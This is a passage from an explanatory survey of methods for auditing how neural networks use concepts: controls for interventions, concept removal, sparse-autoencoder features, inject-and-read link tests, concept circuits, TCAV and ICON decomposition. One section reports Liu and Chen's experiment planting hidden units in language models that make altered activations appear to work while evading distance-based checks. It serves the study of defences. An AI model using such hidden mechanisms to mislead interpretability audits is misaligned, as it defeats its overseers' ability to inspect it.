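These results show that injection can work on real photographs, but the test is less demanding than the one with trains. The symbol and the band seem to be enough to tell the four classes apart, so adding or removing either one is nearly the same as changing the class. With trains, the effect of a concept depends on what else the train contains.

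### General disruption and unnatural activations

Disturbing a network can change its answer even if the concept plays no role. To rule this out, an auditor makes a control intervention, a change of the same size to unrelated units or along a random or unrelated direction. For concept neurons, the auditor overwrites the same number of other units in the same layers, moving their activations about as far. If the control changes the answer just as often, the original result is not evidence about the concept.

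A random direction can be too lenient a control, since a network may respond weakly to most directions. A stricter control is the direction for another concept that matters to the task. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite report no control with unrelated units, although the images whose answers should stay the same partly serve that purpose.

Overwriting units with their medians can also produce an unnatural combination of activations, even when each value is normal by itself. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with two units whose natural activations fill a disc. If the disc has a radius of 1 and its centre at (0, 0), the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Combining the first activation from (1, 0) with the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues also prove that swapping activations between natural inputs will eventually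 produce an unnatural combination unless the natural activations fill a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

An obvious precaution is to measure how far the altered activations are from natural ones. Liu and Chen tested this precaution on four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They added hidden units, or extra inputs to existing units, that had no effect on any test sentence but could become active when someone altered the model's activations. They then made about 1.4 million alterations, many intended to switch the model's next word, for example from "he" to "she" or from "is" to "are". When an alteration succeeded, they turned off the added units or inputs. If the answer reverted, the alteration had worked through a mechanism that the model did not use on the original sentences.

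Measuring distance from natural activations was little or no help in detecting these false successes. Liu and Chen scored each measure by the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which means the false successes were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were. A plausible reason is that the planted mechanisms allowed small, ordinary-looking changes to reverse the answer, whereas genuine successes often required larger changes.

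As a control, Liu and Chen propose repeating the altered run while keeping each monitored unit in the later layers within its range on natural inputs that lead to the same answer. If much of the support for the answer disappears, the alteration depended on abnormal activity. The score was between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted mechanism pushed units outside their normal ranges. It fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal.

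In the same control, at most 0.8% of the successes from standard methods in models without planted mechanisms depended heavily on units outside their normal ranges, which suggests that this problem is rare in ordinary models. But at the same threshold, the control detected at most 2.6% of the false successes that Liu and Chen had produced with abnormal combinations, so such combinations could be common in ordinary models and go undetected.

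The risk is greater when an auditor searches for any change that produces the desired answer. Liu and Chen used an automated search to find directions that do this in models with the more visible kind of planted mechanism. On the pronoun task, between 81% and 100% of the search's successes depended mainly on the planted mechanism. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite also used the expected answers to choose their units, but they adjusted only a single cut-off, which gives a search far less freedom than training an entire direction.

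*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) investigates where the language model Gemma 3 computes the confidence it expresses in words, by changing the model's activations. In a range check, the altered vectors were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long as the originals, roughly matching the natural variation of 0.90 to 1.11. As a control, the researchers made similar changes at the next position in the text, which moved the activations about as far but did not have the same effect on the stated confidence. This is good evidence against general disruption, but weaker evidence against a hidden mechanism like those that Liu and Chen planted, which might exist at one position and not at the next.

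### Surviving copies and damage to other concepts

Removing a concept can fail because the network still has it in another form. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, borrowed the unit test from software development, where it checks whether one part of a program meets a stated requirement. They generated images in 18 classes, each combining one of three layouts, one of three shapes and either a clean or a fuzzy outline. The classes had invented names. A "dax", for example, was a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean outlines. They tested five image networks, each with a linear classifier that predicted the class from the network's output vector.

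They set four requirements:

- When one concept changes in the image and everything else stays the same, the predicted class should change accordingly. The predictions were about 98% accurate.
- A probe that has learned to recognise layouts in images of ovals should also recognise them in images of rectangles. When the training images covered only one combination of the other two concepts, accuracy on new combinations was around 75%. More varied training images raised it.
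- After the removal of layout, a probe should no longer be able to read the layout but should still read the shape and outline. The networks largely passed this test.
- After the same removal, the predicted class should match the true layout only by chance but should still match the shape and outline. All five networks failed, because their predictions continued to match the removed concept far more often than chance.

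So the probe's failure to find a concept did not mean the classifier had lost it. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the classifier may use another part of the vector, which perhaps represents "horizontal ovals" as a concept in its own right. They can't tell whether the fault lies in the networks' representations or in the removal method. That method trains a linear classifier to recognise the concept, projects out its direction, and can then repeat both steps on what is left. The main results come from a single round. Further rounds reduced accuracy for every concept, including those the researchers wanted to keep.

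Both problems can occur in the two-unit layer from the previous section, which outputs *s* + *d* and *d* for an image with stripes of strength *s* and an amount *d* of dry grass. Projecting out the classifier's direction, (1, −1), turns

(*s* + *d*, *d*) into (*d* + *s*/2, *d* + *s*/2)

The original probe can no longer detect stripes, but they now affect both units. Unit 2, which used to respond only to grass, now outputs 0.5 for a fully striped animal on bare ground. A new probe could still partly detect the stripes along the direction (1, 1). Projecting out that direction as well leaves (0, 0), which erases the grass along with the stripes. Projecting out the concept's own direction, (1, 0), instead would have left (0, *d*), removing the stripes and keeping the grass.

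If removing a concept doesn't change the network's answer, that is only weak evidence that the network ignores the concept, because the removal may have been incomplete. The auditor should first train a new probe on the altered activations, since the old probe may fail only because the direction it used is gone. If the new probe can still detect the concept, the removal was incomplete. If it can't, the removal is more likely to be complete, but a linear probe can miss information that later layers could still use.

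To check for damage, the auditor can run probes for other concepts before and after the removal, then repeat the test with the same number of random directions removed instead. If the random removals do as much damage, the auditor has probably removed too much of the vector. If only the original removal damages a particular concept, the removed directions probably encode both that concept and the one the auditor meant to remove.

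### Features that resemble a concept but have no effect

A feature can have almost exactly the right direction and still be useless for removing a concept. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) demonstrated this with a small artificial network that compresses 32 input properties into 8 activations. The network represented 22 of the properties well and dropped the other 10. Because the experiment was artificial, Bal knew the correct direction for each property and could match it to the most similar feature of a sparse autoencoder. A match counted as successful if the absolute cosine similarity was at least 0.90.

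In the first experiment, Bal used one good autoencoder and one with deliberately poor settings. In the poor one, 17 of the 22 matched features were inert: they were never active when their property was present, so setting them to zero could not change anything. The paper's abstract gives this 77% as the share of inert features among successful matches, but only one of the 17 had passed the 0.90 threshold. A more tightly controlled repetition gives a better estimate, with 3 of 18 successful matches inert in the poor autoencoder and 2 of 22 in the good one.

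The two inert matches in the good autoencoder had cosine similarities above 0.999. In each case, the network had stored two properties as opposite directions, and the autoencoder had learned one feature for both. Feature strengths can't be negative, so the feature was active for one property and stayed at zero for the other.

Removing the feature had no effect on the second property, but injecting it with a negative sign did. In one of these cases, the injection changed the intended output 310 times as much as it changed the other outputs on average. The measured effect could be zero if the sign was wrong, so an auditor who tested only removal or only the wrong sign would wrongly conclude that the feature had nothing to do with the property.

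Checking whether the feature is active on inputs that contain the concept would reveal the problem before any intervention. Bal also ran this check on a published autoencoder for the language model GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts and a looser threshold of 0.5. Only 7 had a successful match, and 1 of the matched features was inert. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common the problem is in real models.

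An active feature may also have little effect on its own. Sharma studied a network that identifies 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy, using an autoencoder with 8,192 features to decompose the activations at each of 49 image positions. Sharma selected eight interpretable features, such as those for landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings, and tested each on the 50 image patches where it was strongest.

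Blurring the area around the feature's strongest position changed the predicted family in 22.0% of cases, compared with 4.5% for a random area of the same image. Setting the feature to zero at all 49 positions never changed the prediction and lowered the network's raw score for the correct family by only 0.098 on average, compared with 4.503 for blurring the area.

This is probably because the network combines evidence from many features and positions, so others can compensate for the loss of one. But the two interventions remove different information. Blurring can cover 9 of the 49 positions and hides everything there, including parts of the aircraft that the feature does not represent. The small effect of zeroing one feature therefore doesn't show that the network ignores landing gear. Sharma suggests zeroing groups of related features instead.

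As a control for zeroing, Sharma removed a random feature, which had almost no effect. This is a weak comparison because most features of a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given image, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. A fairer control would remove an unrelated feature that is about as strong in the same image. For a group of features, the control would be an unrelated group of similar size and total strength.

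## Testing whether a network links one concept to another

An auditor who injects concept A can look beyond the final answer and check whether the reading of concept B changes, even if neither concept is one of the network's output classes. The auditor can proceed as follows:

1. Train a probe for B on unaltered inputs and check its accuracy on new ones.
2. Choose inputs on which a link would be visible. If A should rule out B, these are inputs that contain B but not A.
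3. Record the probe's reading of B for each input.
4. Inject A, let the later layers respond, and read B again with the same probe.
5. Repeat the test with a control intervention in place of A.
6. Swap A and B.

The auditor should record the probe's score as well as its classification. If the score falls from 0.99 to 0.55, the classification may still be "present" even though the injection had a considerable effect. The auditor must also repeat the test with the two concepts swapped, because a network that infers "kitchen" from "oven" may not make the reverse inference.

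### A link in one direction

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite ran this test, without the control in step 5, on their network for type A trains. Under the dataset's rules, an empty train cannot have a passenger car. They trained one probe for "empty train" and another for "has a passenger car". Both were about 99% accurate on 1,000 test images, half of which contained the concept. They then injected each concept, using its typical activations, into 1,000 images that contained the other.

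| Injected concept | Images | Reading checked | Changed from present to absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty train | 1,000 trains with a passenger car | Passenger car | 95.6% |
| Passenger car | 1,000 empty trains | Empty train | 2% |

They conclude that the network has learned that empty trains have no passenger cars, but not that a train with a passenger car isn't empty. These statements are logically equivalent, but a network can easily have units for "empty train" that suppress its detection of passenger cars, while detecting a passenger car has no effect on those units.

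The network's answers give this conclusion some support. An empty train without a reinforced car should stop being type A when it gains a passenger car. The earlier injection tests, which prompted this one, produced lower scores for passenger cars. Those scores are consistent with such a gap and don't depend on a probe. However, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite do not report how often injecting a passenger car changed the answer for empty trains alone, which would be the closest comparison with the 2%.

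The result also needs to be replicated. The 2023 and later versions of the work give the same two percentages, although de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite changed how they selected concept neurons after the 2023 version. The later figures therefore appear to be the original measurements, not a second experiment.

### Other explanations for the result

A trained network normally produces the same activations each time it processes an image, so the injection must have caused the changes in the readings. But the injection could have changed the readings even if the network doesn't link the concepts, and the test could have missed a link that exists.

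**The probe may read the overwritten units.** De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021) introduced this kind of probe in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*. For the type A network, the probes read either all 10,480 activations entering or leaving units in the dense layers, or a much smaller selection. Two activations were enough to detect empty trains with 99.4% accuracy. The later papers don't state which activations the probes read in the inject-and-read test. Most concept neurons are in the dense layers, so a probe that reads all of those layers would probably read units that the injection had just overwritten. In that case, the injection may have changed the probe's output directly.

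The composition of the labelled images could even make this happen in only one direction. Suppose 90% of the non-empty trains have a passenger car, but only 30% of the trains without a passenger car are empty. A unit that is active only for passenger cars then has an overlap score of 0.9 as a detector of empty trains, because it is inactive for all empty trains and active for 90% of the others. A unit that is active only for empty trains has a score of 0.3 as a detector of passenger cars.

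With a cut-off between those scores, the auditor would count the passenger-car unit as a concept neuron for "empty train", but would not count the empty-train unit as one for "passenger car". Injecting "empty train" would then directly switch off the passenger-car unit, while injecting "passenger car" would not change the empty-train unit. Probes for the two concepts would show a one-way link even though the units are not connected.

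One result in the 2023 version suggests that the units for passenger cars also carried other information. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite injected the absence of a passenger car into type A trains that should have remained type A. Under the rules, these trains were presumably empty, so they already lacked a passenger car. Yet the network gave the expected answer only 74.5% of the time. They suspected a spurious correlation, but overwriting shared units could have the same effect. The corresponding score in the later version was 99.0%, but those images were not limited to type A trains.

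To test this explanation, an auditor can overwrite the units, hold every other unit at its original activation, and run the probe. If the probe's classification changes, the change didn't require the network's computation. A new probe that reads only later units that weren't overwritten would show whether the effect spreads through the network.

**The network may compute B before A, or alongside it.** This could explain the 2%, because an injection can affect only what the network computes afterwards, but the order of the layers doesn't seem to be the reason. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite found the units for more abstract concepts in later dense layers, and "empty train" is presumably more abstract than "passenger car" because it depends on every wagon. If so, injecting "passenger car" should have been more likely to change the reading for "empty train" than the other way round, but it was less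 likely.

The network more plausibly detects passenger cars and empty trains in parallel. A circle inside a wagon marks it as a passenger car. The network could use the circle to activate its passenger-car units and, separately, to deactivate its empty-train units. It would then handle real images correctly even though neither group of units affects the other. The accuracy of the probes fits this explanation, since a 99% accurate probe for empty trains can't often mistake trains with passenger cars for empty ones. It would then be too strong to conclude that the network never learned the rule, because the network would lack only an internal connection between the two groups of units.

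An auditor could test this by drawing a circle in one wagon of an empty train. If the drawing removes the "empty train" reading but injecting the passenger car concept doesn't, the network probably derives the two concepts separately from the image. If neither removes it, the network has a gap in what it recognises. Injecting the concept at an earlier layer would help locate where the two computations separate.

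**The probe may respond to unnatural activations.** Injecting "empty train" into an image with a passenger car can create a combination of activations that no image would produce, and the researchers trained the probe only on natural ones. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite had earlier tested 12 such probes by moving a grey square across 100 images and mapping where it changed each probe's output. They could explain the pattern by the probe's concept in 94% of the 1,200 maps. For example, one probe's output fell when the square covered the passenger car. This is good evidence that the probes respond to the right parts of an image, but the test doesn't show how they behave after an injection.

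Injecting an unrelated concept would test this explanation, but de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite report no such control for the inject-and-read test. Some concepts, such as open-roof cars, would not work as a control because the network seems to have no dedicated units for them that could be overwritten. "Reinforced car" would be a better choice, because a train with one may or may not have a passenger car. If injecting it into the same 1,000 images also made the passenger-car reading disappear, the original 95.6% would be weak evidence of a link between empty trains and passenger cars.

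A second control could test whether the reading also changes in the other direction. War trains have a passenger car, so injecting "war train" into trains without a passenger car should make the passenger-car reading appear. A probe that outputs "absent" whenever the activations are unfamiliar would fail this test. The 2% result is mildly reassuring because it shows that overwriting a concept's units doesn't disturb every probe, but it comes from a different probe and a different set of units.

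### Overlapping directions

When the auditor uses concept directions, a reading can change through arithmetic alone. Let *a* and *b* be directions of length 1 for concepts A and B, with a cosine similarity of 0.4. The probe for B reads *b* · *h* from the activation vector *h*. If the auditor injects A by adding 5*a*, the reading becomes

*b* · (*h* + 5*a*) = *b* · *h* + 5 × 0.4 = *b* · *h* + 2

The B reading has risen by 2 although the network has not computed anything since the injection. If a reading above 1 counts as B being present, an image that had a reading of 0 before the injection now counts as containing B. The same happens, to some degree, with any two directions that are not at right angles.

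The auditor therefore has to read B in a later layer, after the network has processed the change, but the overlap can affect that reading too. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running vector, called the residual stream, and the injected 5*a* stays in that vector unless a later layer cancels it. A later probe that still reads along *b* will measure the extra 2 units even if no layer connects A with B. Later layers may also respond to those 2 units as they would to a real increase in B, in which case the response is real but caused by the overlap rather than by A.

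The auditor can subtract the overlap before the injection. The direction *a* − 0.4*b* has a B reading of 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 and an A reading of 1 − 0.16 = 0.84. Adding 5.95 times this direction raises the A reading by about 5 and leaves the B reading in that layer unchanged. If B still changes in a later layer, the overlap between *a* and *b* cannot explain the change. The auditor can also add 2*b* alone. If that changes the later B reading as much as adding 5*a* did, the overlap is enough to explain the result.

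Neither check is conclusive. The direction *b* is only an estimate, and later layers may detect B along a slightly different direction that *a* − 0.4*b* still affects. The overlap may also be how the network stores the association, in which case subtracting it would remove what the auditor wants to find. In the experiments by Nicolson and colleagues, the directions for "red" and "triangle" nearly merged when the two always appeared together in training. It is best to report the result with and without the subtraction.

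If each concept has a single direction for both reading and injection, the overlap is the same whichever concept is injected, and adding 5*b* would raise the A reading by 2. The effects can still look unequal if one concept is closer to its threshold than the other. They can also differ in size if the auditor reads a concept along one direction and injects it along another. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) presents a method that learns both directions for each concept. In one example, an image network had correctly classified a photograph as a driveway, and the researchers edited part of the network's representation of it. Encoding the absence of one concept left the class unchanged, but then encoding the presence of another changed it to "runway".

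When each concept has separate directions for injecting and reading it, the effect of A on B depends on A's injection direction and B's reading direction, while the effect of B on A depends on the other two. In the two-unit layer from earlier, stripes move the activations along (1, 0) and grass moves them along (1, 1). Suppose the stripe probe reads only unit 1 and the grass probe reads only unit 2. Injecting one unit of grass raises the stripe reading by 1, but injecting stripes doesn't change the grass reading. Because the stripe probe also responds to grass, an auditor would find a one-way link in a layer where neither concept influences the other.

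### Concept circuits in vision transformers

Testing concepts pair by pair is impractical when a network represents thousands of concepts. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) computes the links between features across the layers of vision transformers and calls the resulting network of links a concept circuit.

They use a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It imitates the transformer's multilayer perceptrons, the blocks in each layer that process every image patch separately. The transcoder converts each block's input into a short list of active features, then predicts the block's output by adding up contributions from the features of that layer and all earlier ones. Each feature therefore has one vector that determines when it becomes active, and further vectors for what it adds to its own and later layers.

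For an earlier feature *s* and a later feature *t*, Chen and colleagues define the raw link as

*w* = (sum of the vectors that *s* adds to the layers between them) · (the vector that activates *t*)

Suppose *s* adds (0.5, 0) to one layer and (0.3, 0.4) to the next, and the vector that activates *t* is (1, 1). The additions sum to (0.8, 0.4), and the dot product of this sum with (1, 1) gives a link of 1.2. The calculation needs no images, so links for the whole network can be computed from the transcoder's weights.

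A raw link is thus another overlap of directions, and it has the same weakness. Many features share the residual stream, so two of them can have a large link even if they are rarely active together. Chen and colleagues reduce this interference by multiplying each raw link by the proportion of cases in which both features are active. If the features with the link of 1.2 are active together in 2% of cases, their weighted link is 0.024. A raw link of 0.3 between features that are active together in 20% of cases has a weighted value of 0.06 and ranks higher.

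To check the links, they took the ten earlier features most strongly linked to each of 50 ImageNet classes, replaced the features' strengths with average values, and measured accuracy. They did this for CLIP, which was trained on images and their captions; DINO, which was trained on unlabeled images; and a transformer trained on ImageNet's class labels.

| Features replaced | CLIP | DINO | Trained on labels |
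|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Random features | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Strongest weighted links | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Strongest raw links | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Most often active together | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

The weighted links identified more important features than raw links or joint activity alone, particularly in CLIP. The random features are a weaker comparison if many of them were inactive on the test images. More importantly, the experiment measures how features affect the class, not how they affect each other. To verify a link from *s* to *t*, an auditor would have to change *s* and see whether *t* changes, as in the inject-and-read test.

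Chen and colleagues also used the links to search for spurious associations in a transformer trained on ImageNet. For each class, they took the feature with the most influence on the class score and looked for earlier features that had strong links to it but were seldom active with it in images of the class. They drew these images from three datasets to reduce the influence of any one dataset's peculiarities. They found links from graffiti to "freight car" and from bird feeders to "hummingbird".

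As evidence that these two links are spurious, Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same ones. They do not report injecting graffiti and checking the freight-car feature. For the earlier work, *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues did collect real photographs of bird feeders without hummingbirds, which four ImageNet classifiers labelled "hummingbird". Some of the photographs showed bees, which have their own class. This is strong evidence that ImageNet classifiers can make the association, but it doesn't show that Chen and colleagues' transformer makes it through the link they computed.

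The search also equates "spurious" with "rare". Chen and colleagues call a feature causal if it is strongly linked to the target and often active together with it. In the invented zebra classifier, dry grass would count as causal because the network relies on it and most zebras stand in it. A valid but unusual feature, such as the brown stripes of a young zebra, could look spurious. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their links do not fully capture causal relations and that a person still has to interpret the features. They also acknowledge that the transcoder only indirectly reflects the attention layers, which exchange information between patches.

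In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) find small sets of connections within a vision transformer that it uses to recognise particular classes. They also find those behind typographic attacks, in which written words in an image mislead CLIP. To test for a link between two named concepts, an auditor would still have to establish what information those connections carry.

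### Missing, legitimate and spurious links

Whether a link should exist depends on a standard from outside the network, as does whether a concept is legitimate. A link is missing if the standard requires it but a well-controlled test doesn't find it. A link that the test does find is legitimate if the standard supports it and spurious if the standard gives it no valid basis. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite propose searching for missing and undesired associations in this way as future work.

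Logical rules are the clearest standard for judging whether a network should link two concepts. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite define concept A as relevant to concept B if, in some situation, the known facts don't establish B but adding A does, without causing a contradiction. For example, knowing only that a train has a reinforced car doesn't establish that it is a war train, but adding that it has a passenger car does. Having a passenger car also establishes that a train is not empty, so the rules support a link between these two concepts, which the network seemed to lack.

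Still, a missing link may do no harm. The rules describe trains, not how a network must recognise them, and de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite caution that a justification derived from rules need not match how the network reached its answer. In a network for another category, type B, long wagons were relevant under the rules, but probes had more difficulty detecting them. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite attribute this to the network having already learned other concepts that made long wagons unnecessary. A missing link is more serious if the network also fails on real images that require the link.

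In a third network, for type C trains, probes could detect whether a train was long, although the rules do not make length relevant to type C. Most type C trains in the data happened to be long, so "long train" is a good candidate for an undesired association. Only an injection could show whether it affects other readings or the answer. An unexpected link can also mean that the rules are incomplete, and de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite suggest using their probes to look for gaps in the rules as well as biases in the network.

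Photographs rarely come with such rules, so researchers rely on human judgement. For each component of the network, Neuhaus and colleagues had a machine-learning researcher inspect an image generated to show what the component responds to and the five training images in which it was strongest. The researcher marked the component as spurious if the generated image mainly showed an object that wasn't part of the class, all five training images contained that object, and heatmaps mostly highlighted something other than the class object. A second person checked the 337 marked components and kept 322. These criteria separate the object from its surroundings. This works for bird feeders, but it would also mark as spurious some context that some people consider a reasonable clue.

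Such a judgement doesn't show how much the network relies on the feature. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, asked online workers to label features as "core" or "spurious" and then added noise to the corresponding parts of the images. In images of ostriches, noise of nearly the same size reduced accuracy by about 6% when it covered a core feature and by 20% when it covered a spurious one.

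## Measuring how far a concept drives a prediction

A learned association matters more if the network's answer depends heavily on it. To measure this dependence, an auditor can shift the activations along a concept direction and record how the score for a class changes. The best-known method calculates the effect of only a tiny shift, which is quick to compute, but a larger shift can have a very different effect.

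### TCAV

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV, is a method that Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, developed for questions such as how sensitive the prediction "zebra" is to stripes. For each photograph of a zebra, the auditor uses a classifier's direction for stripes, *v*, scaled to length 1, to calculate a sensitivity:

*S*(*x*) = lim (ε → 0) [*tₖ*(*h* + ε*v*) − *tₖ*(*h*)] / ε = ∇*tₖ*(*h*) · *v*

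Here *h* is the photograph's activation vector, and *tₖ*(*h*) is the network's raw score for class *k*, before conversion to probabilities. The sensitivity is a directional derivative, the slope of the class score along the concept direction *v*. If the gradient is (2, −1) and *v* is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4.

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images whose sensitivity is positive. If 90 of 100 zebra photographs have a positive sensitivity to stripes, the score is 0.9.

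A classifier produces a direction from any set of images, including a random one, so a single score may be meaningless. Kim and colleagues train the direction many times, typically 500, each time with a new batch of random images as the examples without the concept. They use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, and discard the concept if it doesn't. Nicolson and colleagues instead test whether the concept's average score differs from the average for random directions, which they train to separate one random set of images from another.

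Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used image networks. It linked red to fire engines, stripes to zebras and the concept "female" to aprons, although none of these concepts was among the networks' output classes. The significance test removed a misleading high score for "dotted" in the zebra class at one layer.

"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" also tests TCAV on networks whose behaviour could be partly checked. The researchers printed captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions of the data with different shares of wrong captions. They then measured each network's accuracy on photographs without captions to find out whether it relied on the picture or the caption. For cabs, accuracy and the TCAV score for the picture stayed high in all four networks. For cucumbers, both rose as the captions became less reliable. This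 agreement is encouraging, but it covers only a few cases, and accuracy without captions is only an approximate measure of what a network relied on.

### What the share of positive slopes hides

TCAV uses only the sign of each slope. The table shows four invented sets of 100 zebra photographs.

| Slopes | TCAV score | Average slope |
|---|---|---|
| 90 at +0.001, 10 at −0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0008 |
| 90 at +5, 10 at −5 | 0.9 | 4 |
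| 90 at +0.001, 10 at −5 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| 50 at +5, 50 at −5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The first and second sets both score 0.9, although stripes have almost no influence in the first and a strong influence in the second. Judging by the third set's score, stripes make a "zebra" prediction more likely, but their only substantial effect in that set is to make it less likely.

Kim and colleagues mention that an auditor could consider the size of the slopes. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a version that averages the slopes over all images that the network assigns to the class. The average distinguishes the first three sets, but it is zero for the fourth, even though every photograph in it has a steep slope. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) interprets a TCAV score near 0.5 as no consistent effect. This is accurate, but such a score does not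 necessarily mean that the concept has no effect. An auditor can tell the two cases apart by plotting all the slopes.

The choice of layer can make the score even less informative. If the network performs only linear calculations after the chosen layer, the gradient, and therefore the slope in any one direction, is the same for every image. Nicolson and colleagues point out that the score for that direction must then be exactly 0 or 1. Even a slope of 0.0001 would give a score of 1, so they don't use TCAV in such layers.

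In their melanoma network, the score for rulers also differed between layers, falling above the random baseline in one layer and below it in a later one. The two probes differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so there was little reason to trust one layer over the other. Nicolson and colleagues also tested 16 concepts and 6 classes in a ResNet-50 trained on everyday photographs. For 14% of their scores for agreement between layers, at least a quarter of the layers differed from the rest in whether the concept favoured the class.

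A concept's score can be statistically significant even when it is close to the neutral value of 0.5. Suppose the scores from 500 training runs average 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error of the average is 0.1 / √500, or about 0.0045, so the average is more than four standard errors above 0.5, and the concept passes the t-test.

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, checked how often this test accepts concepts that should be irrelevant. They chose colours for the class "apron" and textures for "great white shark". TCAV's t-test found a significant effect in 100% of cases. They proposed a permutation test instead:

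1. Shuffle the concept labels among the example images, so that they no longer correspond to anything visible.
2. Train a direction on the shuffled labels and calculate its score.
3. Repeat this, for example 500 times.
4. Count how many of these directions have a score at least as far from neutral as the real one. Their share is the p-value.

The permutation test found 5% of the colour concepts and 13% of the texture concepts significant, and none after correcting for the number of tests. Pfau and colleagues explain that the t-test underestimates how much the scores of meaningless directions vary. Their choice of controls relies on intuition, since a network could conceivably use colour to recognise an apron. But an auditor has little reason to trust a test's result for a relevant concept if the test also finds every supposedly irrelevant concept significant.

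### Slopes and finite changes

Even a reliable slope describes only what happens close to the original activations. Suppose the stripe reading is *r* and contributes 3 × max(0, *r* − 1) to the score for "zebra". At a reading of 0.5 the slope is zero, so TCAV doesn't count the image as positive, but raising the reading to 2 would add 3 to the score. Suppose that in another network the contribution equals *r* but is capped at 1. At a reading of 0.9 the slope is 1, but raising the reading further can add at most 0.1.

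A finite change measures the response directly. Pfau and colleagues add a fixed amount of the concept, run the rest of the network again and calculate

*s*(*x*) = *pₖ*(*h* + α*v*) − *pₖ*(*h*)

where *pₖ* is the probability that the network gives to class *k*. They used α = 10, with *v* scaled to length 1.

To compare this measure with TCAV's slopes, they used microscope images of lymph nodes. They increased the contrast of all the cancerous tissue in the training images, which let the network use contrast as a clue. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3% and recorded how much the prediction changed. Given a pair of images, the finite change identified the one more sensitive to contrast 92% of the time, while the slopes did so 45% of the time, no better than guessing. On pictures of clothes with artificial textures, the finite change was right 64% of the time and the slopes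 53%.

The finite change was clearly better in the medical test but only modestly better in the other. The comparison is somewhat unfair to TCAV, which Kim and colleagues designed to describe whole classes. Pfau and colleagues also count images when they describe a class. They take the share whose probability does not fall and subtract 0.5, which again discards the size of the effect.

The average change is more informative, but an auditor still can't tell from it whether any answer changed. Suppose a network chooses between "zebra" and "dog", and adding stripes raises the probability of "zebra" by 0.10 in every image. A rise from 0.45 to 0.55 changes every answer, while a rise from 0.55 to 0.65 changes none. An auditor should therefore report both the average change and the number of changed answers, next to the same figures for a control intervention. The step also has to be small enough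 to keep the activations realistic, which is less of a concern with slopes.

### Concepts that occur together

Neither slopes nor finite changes can isolate a concept's effect on a prediction if the direction represents more than its label. Nicolson and colleagues showed this with the network they trained on images in which all red objects were triangles but not all triangles were red. Red had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangle", but not when colour and shape were unrelated.

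They think the network probably didn't use red, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles. The high score would then result from the overlap between the directions for "red" and "triangle". But perfect accuracy shows only that the network can classify these images without relying on red. Red could still contribute to its predictions, because it always appeared with a triangle in the training data. A more direct test would be to show the network red striped squares, which were not in that data.

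Ranking concepts by probe accuracy has the same weakness, because a probe can detect one concept through another correlated with it.

### Dividing the variance among concepts

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, test all the concepts together. Their method, whose name stands for Independent Canonical Concepts, asks what share of the variation in a layer's activations each concept accounts for once the others are taken into account. The auditor needs a set of inputs that the network did not train on, with labels for every concept and for the outcome that the network predicts. The outcome goes into the analysis as if it were another concept. For each layer, the method works as follows:

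1. **Standardise.** Rescale every activation and every concept to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. **Find a matching pair.** Search for a weighted sum of activations and a weighted sum of concepts that vary together as much as possible. This technique is called partial least squares.
3. **Subtract and repeat.** Remove from both tables what the pair accounts for, then look for the next pair. Stop when a new pair would add less than 1% to the total association between activations and concepts.
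4. **Measure each pair.** Calculate how much of the layer's variance belongs to the pair's weighted sum of activations, and how much of that the concepts can explain in a linear regression.
5. **Divide the credit.** Rank the concepts by their weight in the pair and add them to the regression in that order. Each concept receives credit only for the variance that the ones before it did not explain.
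6. **Add up.** Sum each concept's credit over all the pairs. Whatever remains is unexplained.

The shares, including the unexplained one, always add up to 1, which makes it possible to compare layers of different sizes.

Suppose a layer has a single activation that responds to sex and to no other concept on the list. Sex explains 40% of its variance. Income has a correlation of 0.5 with sex, so if tested separately it would appear to explain 0.5² × 40% = 10%. ICON ranks sex first because sex has the larger weight, then attributes the full 40% to sex and none to income. If income came first, it would receive 10% and sex would receive the remaining 30%.

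The data alone cannot determine which concept accounts for the shared 10%. Rane and colleagues deliberately attribute it to the stronger concept to reduce false alarms. As a result, ICON can understate a weaker concept that the network does use. The risk is greatest for a shortcut that closely follows the outcome, since ICON may attribute the shortcut's effect to the outcome itself.

#### Tests with known answers

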